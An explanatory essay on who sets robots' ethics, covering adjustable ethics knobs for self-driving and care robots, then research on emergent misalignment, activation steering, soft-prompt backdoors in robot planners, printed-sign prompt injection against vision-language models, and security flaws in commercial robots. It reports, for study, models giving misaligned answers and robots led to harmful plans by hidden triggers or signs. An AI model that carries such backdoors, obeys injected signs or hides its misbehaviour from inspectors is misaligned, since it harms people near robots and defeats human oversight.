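If a care robot has to choose between a resident's health and her independence, someone must decide which comes first. The maker could decide for all its customers, lawmakers could decide for all makers, or each owner could choose a setting. Supporters of letting owners choose argue that people disagree about ethics and should be able to follow their own views. Opponents reply that some owners will protect themselves in ways that harm others. Much of the dispute is about self-driving cars, because a car can make its passengers safer by putting strangers at risk.

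### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a knob that sets what a self-driving car does when it cannot avoid killing someone. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passenger to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passenger. In impartial mode, it counts all lives equally and minimises deaths. The passenger sets the knob in advance and can change it later, for example when she has a child on board.

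Their first argument is about what people will buy. If the law made the impartial setting compulsory, many people might refuse to use self-driving cars, even though the cars could be much safer than human drivers. If makers chose the setting, competition would push them to favour passengers, who decide which car to buy or rent. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* says protecting occupants is already the dominant paradigm in vehicle design, with a few exceptions such as bumper standards.

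Their second argument is legal. A driver who kills several pedestrians to save her own life may escape punishment by pleading necessity. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger himself, so the defence may not cover him. With a knob, the person in danger makes the choice and may be able to plead necessity as a driver would, though she could still have to pay compensation. If only people outside the car are in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

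Real accidents involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob with a continuous scale. The passenger gives her own life a weight x between 0 and 1, and a person outside the car gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each person's weight by their chance of dying and chooses the action with the lower result.

Suppose x is 0.6, so the car gives the passenger's life a weight of 0.6 and the pedestrian's a weight of 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car chooses the lower score and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

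The car endangers the pedestrian whenever the pedestrian's risk is less than x/(1 − x) times the passenger's. That ratio is 1.5 when x is 0.6, but 99 when x is 0.99. At 0.99, the car would kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death.

Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would extend that far. Although they invented the knob, they want legislators or courts to limit how selfish its settings can be, and they expect insurers to charge more to passengers who choose selfish settings. Citing *Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014), an early attack on adjustable ethics in cars, they add that a maker whose knob allowed an illegal choice would share the liability.

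### Care robots with limits

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Adam Poulsen proposes care robots that adapt to each patient's values, but only in situations the designers have chosen in advance, and only once they have made the robot physically safe. The patient would in effect program the robot herself "within specific safety limits". For example, his wheelchair lets an impatient user steer until she is about to hit someone. He would not give a surgical robot the same freedom, because an ethical decision during an operation could injure the patient.

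Poulsen reports that a study with 102 participants found a care robot of this kind acceptable and usable. This suggests that people would welcome the adjustments, but it does not show what the limits should be. He and his co-authors disagree about what a robot should do when a patient asks it for a fourth glass of wine. Poulsen thinks designers should put the patient's wellbeing ahead of her pleasure. Erica Neely thinks the robot should probably refuse if the patient has agreed to let it look after her health, but should bring the wine if she uses it only for help with physical tasks. Neely adds that even a robot that looks after a patient's health might reasonably bring the wine in palliative care.

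Ramanayake and Nallur tested their simulated medicine robot with four profiles in six cases, which combined a painkiller, blood pressure medicine or insulin with either no missed doses or two. The profile made no difference in the two insulin cases or when the resident had already missed two doses of blood pressure medicine, but it changed the robot's behaviour in the other three. With blood pressure medicine and no missed doses, for example, the robot that favoured wellbeing raised the alarm after the first broken promise, while the one with a strong preference for autonomy and a high tolerance for risk waited for a second.

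Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 to 5. The four profiles' average ratings ranged only from about 3.9 to 4.3. The ethicists had to take each robot's assigned character into account, so a high rating does not mean they would have chosen that character for a real resident. One ethicist gave two autonomy-focused robots only a 3 for raising the alarm over blood pressure medicine, expecting such robots to respect the resident's choice even when the experts disagreed.

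There was also no combination of settings that would make the robot strict about painkillers but lenient about blood pressure medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that a facility could handle such a case by editing the store of expert judgements. But an owner who can edit those judgements can also remove the limit they place on the settings.

### The case for taking the choice away

The first version of Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* did not discuss owners' settings, but in 2018 they recommended building the ethical rules into the robot where neither owners nor support engineers could access them. This would stop a care home from silencing alerts through a menu, but it would also stop a resident from choosing fewer reminders. The maker, whom Vanderelst and Winfield also distrust, would control everyone's settings.

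Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory setting in cars that minimises the risk of harm to everyone in traffic. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) outlines their example, in which three people travel in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. Only one car's occupants can survive a crash. The mandatory setting saves the pair, so one person dies. If both cars are instead set to protect their own occupants, and chance decides which car's occupants survive, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Someone who doesn't know which seat she will be in has a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory setting and a one-in-two chance under the self-protective ones.

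Gogoll and Müller argue that owners would not voluntarily choose the impartial setting, even if it is safer for everyone, because they would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if all do so. The following example uses invented numbers for Ana and Ben, who each own a self-driving car. Each number is the owner's chance of being killed, in deaths per million journeys.

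| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses impartial** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 4, Ben 1 |
| **Ana chooses selfish** | Ana 1, Ben 4 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Choosing the selfish setting cuts Ana's risk from 2 to 1 if Ben's car is impartial, and from 4 to 3 if his car is selfish. The selfish setting is therefore safer for her whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. Both choose it, so each faces a risk of 3. A rule that forced both cars to be impartial would cut each owner's risk to 2.

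This result depends on several assumptions:

- **Selfishness costs more than it saves.** Each switch to selfish saves the owner 1 and costs the other person 2. If it saved the owner 2 and cost the other person 1, two selfish cars would be safer for both owners than two impartial ones.
- **Owners care only about themselves.** If Ana counted Ben's risk as more than half as important as her own, she would choose the impartial setting whatever he did.
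- **Selfishness is free.** If an insurer charged an owner more for the selfish setting than she thought one unit of risk was worth, she would choose the impartial one.
- **Neither owner can respond to the other.** If they could see each other's settings, each might agree to stay impartial as long as the other did.

The insurance premiums that Contissa and colleagues expect could therefore solve the problem without a mandatory setting, if the premiums were high enough. The example also leaves out pedestrians. Someone who walks everywhere bears part of the risk from cars with selfish settings and has no setting to change.

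A mandatory setting also needs an agreed definition of impartiality. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can drive on, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Driving on causes fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1.8. But the philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule that protects whoever would be worst off. Under his rule the car would swerve, because nobody would then face a risk above 60%. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. A person who didn't know which of the four she would be would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car drove on and a 45% chance if it swerved. Minimizing expected deaths and Leben's rule both treat the four people as equals, so a legislator who wanted impartial cars would still have to choose between the two rules. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that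 cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested whether people feel this temptation. Their 2016 paper *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* republishes the paper with notes. Scores in the table run up to 100.

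| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it would save one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely would you be to buy each kind of car? | Median of 50 for a car that protects its passengers; 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member |
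| 267 | How would you divide 100 points between different programs? | A program that kills the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below 50 in every scenario |
| 393 | Would you consider buying a car if the government required it to minimise deaths? | Median of 21 with the requirement, 59 without |

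The fourth survey shows the dilemma most directly. Participants gave a self-sacrificing program similar scores for its morality and for their comfort with it in other people's cars, but gave it fewer points when choosing for themselves. The scores measure how strongly people felt, so a median of 19 does not mean 19% would buy the car.

Participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a relative in the car than when they imagined being alone, though they still leaned towards approving it. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined themselves alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised deaths. Most cars carry only one person, so the reluctance to buy such a car might apply to fewer journeys than the main result suggests.

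Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could lead to more deaths by delaying self-driving cars. They cite an estimate that such cars could prevent up to 90% of accidents. Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them, and a mandatory impartial setting would prevent another five. If the mandate delayed the cars by one year, it would take 180 years to make up for the 900 deaths the cars would have prevented. The conclusion depends on how well survey answers predict actual purchases, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions about such a new issue may change.

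### Later experiments

Some later experiments found people more willing to put others first. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive a virtual car and choose between two lanes with different obstacles. Participants generally spared as many people as possible. This fits the approval that Bonnefon and colleagues found but does not test their result about buying, because participants were driving, not choosing a product.

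*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports a closer test. In four experiments, people were asked to program their own cars to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians rather than making the selfish choice that Gogoll and Müller predict, although the choice also depended on how much risk of injury they perceived.

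The studies may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' study could refuse to buy the car, while those in de Melo and colleagues' study had to program it one way or the other. A chance of injury is also easier to accept than certain death. If de Melo's result holds for real owners, fewer of them would choose selfish settings than the dilemma implies, but those who did could still endanger everyone else.

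### What surveys can show about real settings

The surveys are good evidence that many people approve of a rule they would rather not live under themselves, which is a useful caution for a maker or legislator who expects approval to turn into sales. They are weaker evidence of what people would do if they could actually adjust a car's ethics, because respondents were not spending their own money or weighing the setting against a car's price and comfort. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns that such surveys may not adequately reflect the real situation.

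The wording also leaves out that a car owner is sometimes a pedestrian, whose safety then depends on other people's settings. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) reports a proposal that participants should imagine themselves as the pedestrian too. That would bring the question closer to the position of Ana, who gains from her own selfish setting but loses from Ben's.

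A bigger difficulty is that the dilemmas are rare and have certain outcomes. A real setting would more often affect ordinary driving, such as how much room a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist. Moving a few centimetres closer to the cyclist might slightly reduce the risk of hitting an oncoming lorry. Someone who would never agree to kill ten pedestrians might accept that trade without thinking of it as an ethical choice, so her answer about the pedestrians cannot be used to predict how she would set the distance. Even knowing exactly what owners want would not settle what risks they are entitled to impose on cyclists.

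### Who bears the risk

The main objection to owners' settings applies when they shift risk to someone else. The prisoner's dilemma depends on that shift. If Ana's setting changed only her own risk, it would not endanger Ben, and a mandate could not make either of them safer by restraining the other. The case for adjustment is strongest when the person choosing bears the consequences, as when a resident tells her robot to stop reminding her about painkillers. Vanderelst and Winfield's recommendation would rule out both kinds of adjustment.

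Sometimes someone other than the owner bears the consequences. When a care home sets its robot to log missed painkillers, the resident suffers the pain, so by this test the choice should be hers. A parent who sets a car's ethics knob to altruistic gives up her child's safety as well as her own.

Who an adjustment puts at risk can change with the situation. A fast wheelchair endangers only its user in an empty corridor, but it also endangers other people in a crowded one. Poulsen's safety limit protects those people only if the wheelchair's owner cannot switch it off.

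## Changing the behaviour of trained models

One line of code determined whether the shell-game robot helped or harmed, and Vanderelst and Winfield could rewrite it because they knew what it meant. A neural network has no such line, so turning it against people requires changing what it has learned or finding an input that misleads it. Experiments since 2025 have done both. Some of the changes were tiny, but their effects were harder to predict than the effect of a minus sign in the robot's code.

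### How a trained model comes to control a robot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the example answers more probable. The model's refusals and priorities come from this process, and no single weight contains any of them.

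The simplest way to control a robot with such a model is to use it as a planner. Given a request for coffee, the model writes a list of steps, and ordinary software turns each step into movement. A model that also accepts images can choose a command, such as stopping or turning left, from a camera picture. A vision-language-action model is a single network that produces movements directly from the camera image and the instruction, without a written plan.

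### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its answers on unrelated subjects became harmful too, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw and didn't warn about it.

After the fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It called for AI to enslave humans in some answers and recommended violence in others. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models. GPT-4o itself graded the answers for harm, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones.

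The model did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. Another model, which they fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. A safety test that only checks for refusals could therefore pass a model that gives dangerous answers to innocent questions.

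Betley and colleagues also describe later experiments in which models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports showed misalignment rates of up to 40%. If the same thing happened in a care robot, a company that trained it to sell residents risky investments might also make it give them dangerous advice about their medicine. None of these experiments tested a robot, however, and Betley and colleagues warn that answers to their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

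Emergent misalignment is of little use to someone with a narrow interest. The company in this example wants sales, and it would soon lose customers if its robot occasionally recommended violence. The effect also requires a lot of bad data. When researchers mixed insecure code with harmless examples, at least 75% of the code had to be insecure before the model became broadly misaligned. The greater danger may be that an owner or maker trains a model for a modest selfish purpose and does not notice what else has changed.

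### The nearest thing to a minus sign

Follow-up experiments have looked inside the models for something like the shell-game robot's single line. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can search these for directions that correspond to a recognisable trait. If h is the list of activations and v is one of these directions, they can steer the model by replacing h with

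h′ = h + c·v

A positive c strengthens the trait and a negative c weakens it, so the sign of one number determines the direction of the change, much as it did in the shell game.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active when a model trains on bad answers in many fields. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models. This produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in well-behaved models and could bring the rate almost back to normal in misaligned ones. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned from ordinary text how a villain talks, and the narrow fine-tuning made that knowledge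 more active.

These results fit West and Aydin's suggestion that someone could reverse a model's sense of good and bad without changing much else. They don't show the more worrying part of the suggestion, that improving a model's ethics makes the reversal easier.

The change to the weights can be small as well. Engineers often fine-tune a model by leaving a grid of weights, W, as it is and adding a correction to it:

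W′ = W + s·b·aᵀ

Here a and b are two lists of numbers that training finds, and s is a fixed scale. If the grid has 5,000 rows and columns, it contains 25 million weights, but the two lists together contain only 10,000 numbers. According to Betley and colleagues, later experiments produced emergent misalignment with a single correction of this kind. So a small edit can be enough, but a person could not write it by hand or tell what it does by reading the numbers, as a programmer can with a minus sign.

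### Disputes about how deep the change goes

Researchers agree that emergent misalignment exists, but not on what causes it or how easily it goes away. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that further training on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse it, which would help an owner who wants to repair a corrupted model.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the repair is so easy. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on financial questions, alternating between risky answers and safe ones. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and a second round of risky answers did little harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

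Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work had reported that the correction's numbers turned suddenly when the behaviour changed. The team saw such a turn in the first round of training but not in later rounds, so an inspector could not rely on it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that this internal evidence is only a correlation and that the critics did not test it by intervening in the model. It cites earlier work in which separately trained models developed nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In its own experiments, removing the shared directions completely prevented the misalignment from returning during a second pass through the training data. Milder methods, which only penalised the directions, had failed in other studies because training produced the same behaviour in another way.

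*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes, more simply, that narrow fine-tuning may just wear away a model's earlier safety training. This could explain only part of the effect, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a model that had never had safety training.

The damage from narrow fine-tuning is also uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a fine-tuned model's scores varied from question to question, and that its activations on a question before fine-tuning could help predict its score on that question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules to teach the model the narrow task without the broader harm, but none clearly worked.

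### A hidden trigger in a robot's planner

Someone who wants control over when a robot misbehaves can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *Emergent Misalignment*, their first paper on the subject, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger. The resulting misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so anyone who tested the models without it would have seen nothing wrong.

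Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted a backdoor in a robot's planner (*MuTRAP*, 2025; accepted by the robotics conference IROS for 2026). They started from a common setup in which a large language model on a central server serves many robots. Each robot has its own soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that it sends with every request. The soft prompt adapts the general model to the robot's job, much as written instructions would, but people can't read it.

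The backdoor was entirely in the soft prompt, which took the place of 64 words or parts of words. The researchers trained the soft prompt on 5,000 household tasks and left the central model unchanged. In most tests they used two triggers and altered 10% of the training examples, or about 500, for each. They repeated this with seven language models, the largest with about eight billion weights.

When a request contained a trigger, the planners produced between 97.3% and 100% of the steps in the harmful plan. When it didn't, their plans were at least 99.4% free of harmful steps. These figures measure written plans rather than robot movements, and partly completed plans count towards them. For example, one harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, pick it up and cut someone's hand. A planner that wrote only the first two would have scored 67%, although a robot that followed them would have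 hurt nobody.

Al Nahian and colleagues then ran plans without triggers in a simulated home. In all five models they tested, average success over six tasks was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it, but results on individual tasks varied widely. One model's success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. An owner who saw a robot get worse at one task would have no particular reason to suspect sabotage.

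Al Nahian and colleagues report one physical demonstration, in which a robot arm on a wheeled base was asked to serve an apple but picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. They give no number of physical trials, so the near-perfect success rates apply only to the written plans. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, attributes these rates to "various robot models" and presents the experiment as a warning about humanoids, but the seven models were language models and the robot was not a humanoid. He also calls the flaw almost impossible to detect, although Al Nahian and colleagues list possible defences, which they did not test.

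The attacker must first supply training data or control the tuning, and later get a trigger into a request. A maker could easily do the first, and so could a contractor who adapts robots for hospitals or hotels. An intruder would have to slip altered examples into someone else's data. A maker might use the same technique to give a robot a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition to favour one person or organisation.

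*TrapVLA* (2026) extends the idea to vision-language-action models, using text triggers to cause failures chosen in advance. A backdoor may be harder to catch in these models because a network that goes straight from images to movement need not produce a written plan. When a planner does output a written step, such as picking up a knife, a runtime guard could check it before the robot moves.

### Instructions in the robot's view

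An attacker may not need to change the model. A model that reads text in camera images may treat a written sign as an instruction, which gives a stranger some control over what the robot does while the sign is in view. Like the stickers on the stop sign, this is not reprogramming.

The idea grew out of older work on misleading objects. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) designed an object whose appearance made navigation programs stop early or follow a different route. They needed full access to the program's internals to design it. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) argues that attackers who use text need no such access, because robots controlled by vision-language models treat writing on a wall as a legitimate command.

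The most thorough tests come from *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which the team presented in 2026 at SaTML, a conference on AI and security. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the robot or its software but knows its task and standing instructions, and can try out signs on the same model beforehand. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller model with public weights.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three tests used images that the researchers had not used when designing the signs. For the last two, they printed signs on paper and photographed them with a real robotic vehicle's camera.

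| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks the dangerous roof (simulated images) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone mistakes another car for a police car (simulated images) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car chooses an unsafe action (images from a public driving dataset) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Vehicle gets the command to drive on, sign on the obstacle ahead (real photographs) | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
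| Vehicle gets the command to drive on, sign beside the route (real photographs) | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

InternVL often made the dangerous choice even without a sign, so the signs explain only part of its results. In the driving test, signs raised its rate of dangerous choices by 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better. If they are right, improving a robot's ability to read medicine labels would also make it easier to mislead with a sign.

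In the simulated flights, a drone that had always landed on the safe roof landed on the dangerous one in 92% of runs once a sign was there. For the real vehicle, the researchers photographed the scene in different lighting and positions and recorded the model's commands, so the results don't measure how often the vehicle would collide. In one case, GPT-4o's output mentioned that driving forward could cause a collision, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe and gave the command anyway.

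Only some signs work. In one example, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite two plain signs telling it to go, but it followed one of them after the sign's colours were changed. The researchers used an automated search to find effective signs, and wording mattered more than appearance. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people near a robot might not understand the order it was following.

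The security company VicOne gave a more dramatic demonstration at a conference in Taiwan. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, a news report from June 2026, its robot dog made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher put a leaflet with words about fighting in front of the picture, the dog threw punches instead. VicOne, which sells protection against such attacks, had trained the dog's model itself and gave no success rate. The demonstration shows that a sign can change a robot's physical movement, which the vehicle test did not measure. It does not show how often this would work on a robot that someone else had built.

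Signs are one of several ways to misuse a model without retraining it. Al Nahian and colleagues cite other studies in which researchers bypassed the refusals of robots controlled by language models.

### How learned values compare with written ones

A robot's written rules and its trained behaviour are open to different people, and they fail in different ways.

| Change | Access and skill | Does inspection reveal it? | Does it survive later training? |
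|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a line of an ethical layer | Permission to edit the program, and knowledge of which line matters | Yes, if the inspector can read the code | Yes, because training does not alter the line |
| Fine-tuning on narrow, harmful data | A set of examples and access to a fine-tuning service | Varied questions can reveal it; the weights are unreadable | Harmless training can reverse it, but researchers dispute how easily |
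| Planting a backdoor in a planner | Control over some of the training data, then a way to get the trigger into a request | Ordinary tests are likely to miss it | Untested for MuTRAP |
| Placing a sign in view | No access to the robot, but trials on the same model | People can see the sign; the robot itself is unchanged | The sign makes no lasting change |

Fine-tuning a model requires less knowledge of how it works than editing its code. Betley and colleagues only had to supply examples. They did not have to find the part of GPT-4o that governs its behaviour, or even see its weights, which OpenAI keeps private. But they gave up control over the result. Training on insecure code had effects that surprised them, whereas the minus sign did exactly what the formula implied.

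Trained models are also harder to inspect. Someone who can read the ethical layer's code can find the minus sign without running the robot, but an inspector of a trained model mostly has to ask it questions and judge the answers. If a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten independent answers would all look fine, and about a 1% chance that twenty would. Betley and colleagues selected their eight questions, so everyday requests might reveal the problem less often.

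More questions of the same kind would not expose a good backdoor because they would lack the trigger, but adding random words might. In a test with ten triggers, Al Nahian and colleagues found that other words set off the harmful plan up to 2.5% of the time. At the 2.5% rate, an inspector who added random words to 100 requests would have a 92% chance of seeing the plan at least once if the attempts were independent. They may not be, since some words could be much more likely than others to set it off. The inspector would also have to suspect a backdoor in the first place.

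Examining a model's training data may not reveal that the data will make the model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned by learning insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with known bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a person reading its training data would have found only harmless-looking numbers.

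Backdoors can survive later training. Betley and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which they survived safety training. MuTRAP's backdoor is easier to remove in one respect, because it exists only in the soft prompt. An owner could remove it by discarding that prompt and training a new one from scratch, without changing the central model. But he would need training data that he had good reason to trust, and the experiment with numbers suggests that reading through the data would not be enough to show that it was safe.

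## What security tests of robots on sale have found

An intruder has to gain control of a robot before reprogramming it, and security researchers attack robots on the market to find out how that could happen. Since 2025 they have taken over humanoid robots from within Bluetooth range. They have also found flaws that would let a stranger steer a robot dog used by armed forces, or look through the cameras of other people's vacuum cleaners. Most of these tests stop once the researcher has control, so they show more about who could reprogram a robot than about what an intruder could then do with it.

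### From purchase to publication

Researchers usually buy the robot they attack, since breaking into someone else's could be illegal and could injure a bystander. Mayoral-Vilches opened up his Unitree G1, copied the software from its storage, worked out what the programs did, and watched the robot's network traffic. Makers rarely publish their code, so much of the work is reconstructing it from its compiled form. A reader of Winfield's blog had wondered whether compiled code would make the one-line change harder. The tests suggest that it slows intruders down but doesn't stop them. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who took over a G1 without plugging in a cable, spent about three months on the robot, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

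The researcher then tells the maker privately and waits before publishing. Alias Robotics, the company Mayoral-Vilches works for, allows 90 days, according to its *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*. A published flaw normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10. The score reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not how likely anyone is to try.

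Makers respond very differently to reports of flaws. On 1 March 2026, a researcher who calls himself tokay0 told SharkNinja about a flaw in its Shark robot vacuums. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the company acknowledged the report, later promised a fix by 10 July and missed that date. He published his findings in July while the flaw was still open, which put pressure on SharkNinja but also revealed the flaw to intruders.

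Unitree responded better to security researchers in 2026 than in 2025. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the company answered once and then stopped replying after Mayoral-Vilches and two other researchers audited its G1 robot in 2025. In 2026 it paid Laflamme $5,000 and, within about two months, closed one of the security gaps he had reported. Paganini writes that Laflamme considered the collaboration close to ideal.

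Researchers were already testing robots this way in 2017. IOActive (2026), a security company, says it examined more than a dozen robots that year and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. The makers included SoftBank, whose Nao robots played the shell game, and Universal Robots, which sells arms that work alongside people in factories. The team later exploited flaws in such arms. In the same year, Davide Quarta and colleagues found ways to bypass authentication in an industrial robot's controller and hidden ways into its firmware. Mayoral-Vilches cites their work as evidence that hands-on tests reveal flaws nobody would predict from a model of the system.

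### Robots that obey anyone on the network

Some robots do not require a login. On 27 July 2026 Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory on a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. It describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. One lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page, watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop. Another lets a person with an altered copy of the app join a session without the operator noticing.

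The third flaw is the most worrying for people near the robot. The app and the robot do not check that their messages are genuine, so an attacker on the local network can cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator would then be unable to stop the robot if it were heading for someone. INCIBE scores the three flaws between 7.7 and 8.7 and lists none as exploited. It does not give the number of robots tested. Some of the same researchers contributed to an earlier INCIBE advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), which covers three other flaws in the robot, one of them critical.

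Another common mistake is to treat text from outside as a command. A program may expect a name or a number but pass whatever it receives to the operating system. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a flaw of this type in the software that controls the company's robot arms. An attacker who could reach one of the controller's network services could run commands on the controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

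That score is for an attacker who can already reach the service, which is possible only if the owner has switched it on. The company says its arms are not designed to be directly accessible from the internet, so an intruder would normally have to get into the factory's network first. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting it. The advisory covers control of the computer and describes no test in which someone moved an arm.

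### The Unitree G1

The G1 has had more scrutiny than most robots. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) combined separate investigations of it. They found that during Wi-Fi setup over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link, the robot accepted unchecked text and ran parts of it as commands. Encryption should have kept strangers out, but they report that every G1 used the same keys, as did four other Unitree models. They confirmed that several G1s shared a key but do not say how many they tested. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could take over any other within radio range and gain root access, the administrator's right to read and change everything on the computer.

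The researchers still called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. When comparing it with the rest of the industry, they said it had no secrets written into its software, which contradicts their own account of the shared keys.

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published his findings on the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 for research and education. By then the key he needed was different for each robot. However, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service would supply it to any customer logged in to a valid account, without checking whether the customer owned the robot. Using the key and a memory error in the setup program, Laflamme gained root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. He also found that an attacker on the local network could get in through the robot's chatbot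 service.

According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, and the computer he took over also controls the camera and speakers. He says an intruder could use this access to spy, replace the robot's AI models, alter its movement software or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kg. He presents these as possibilities, not as results of his test. Such changes to the robot's models and software would be reprogramming in the full sense, and a replaced model could carry a backdoor like the one Al Nahian and colleagues planted in their planner.

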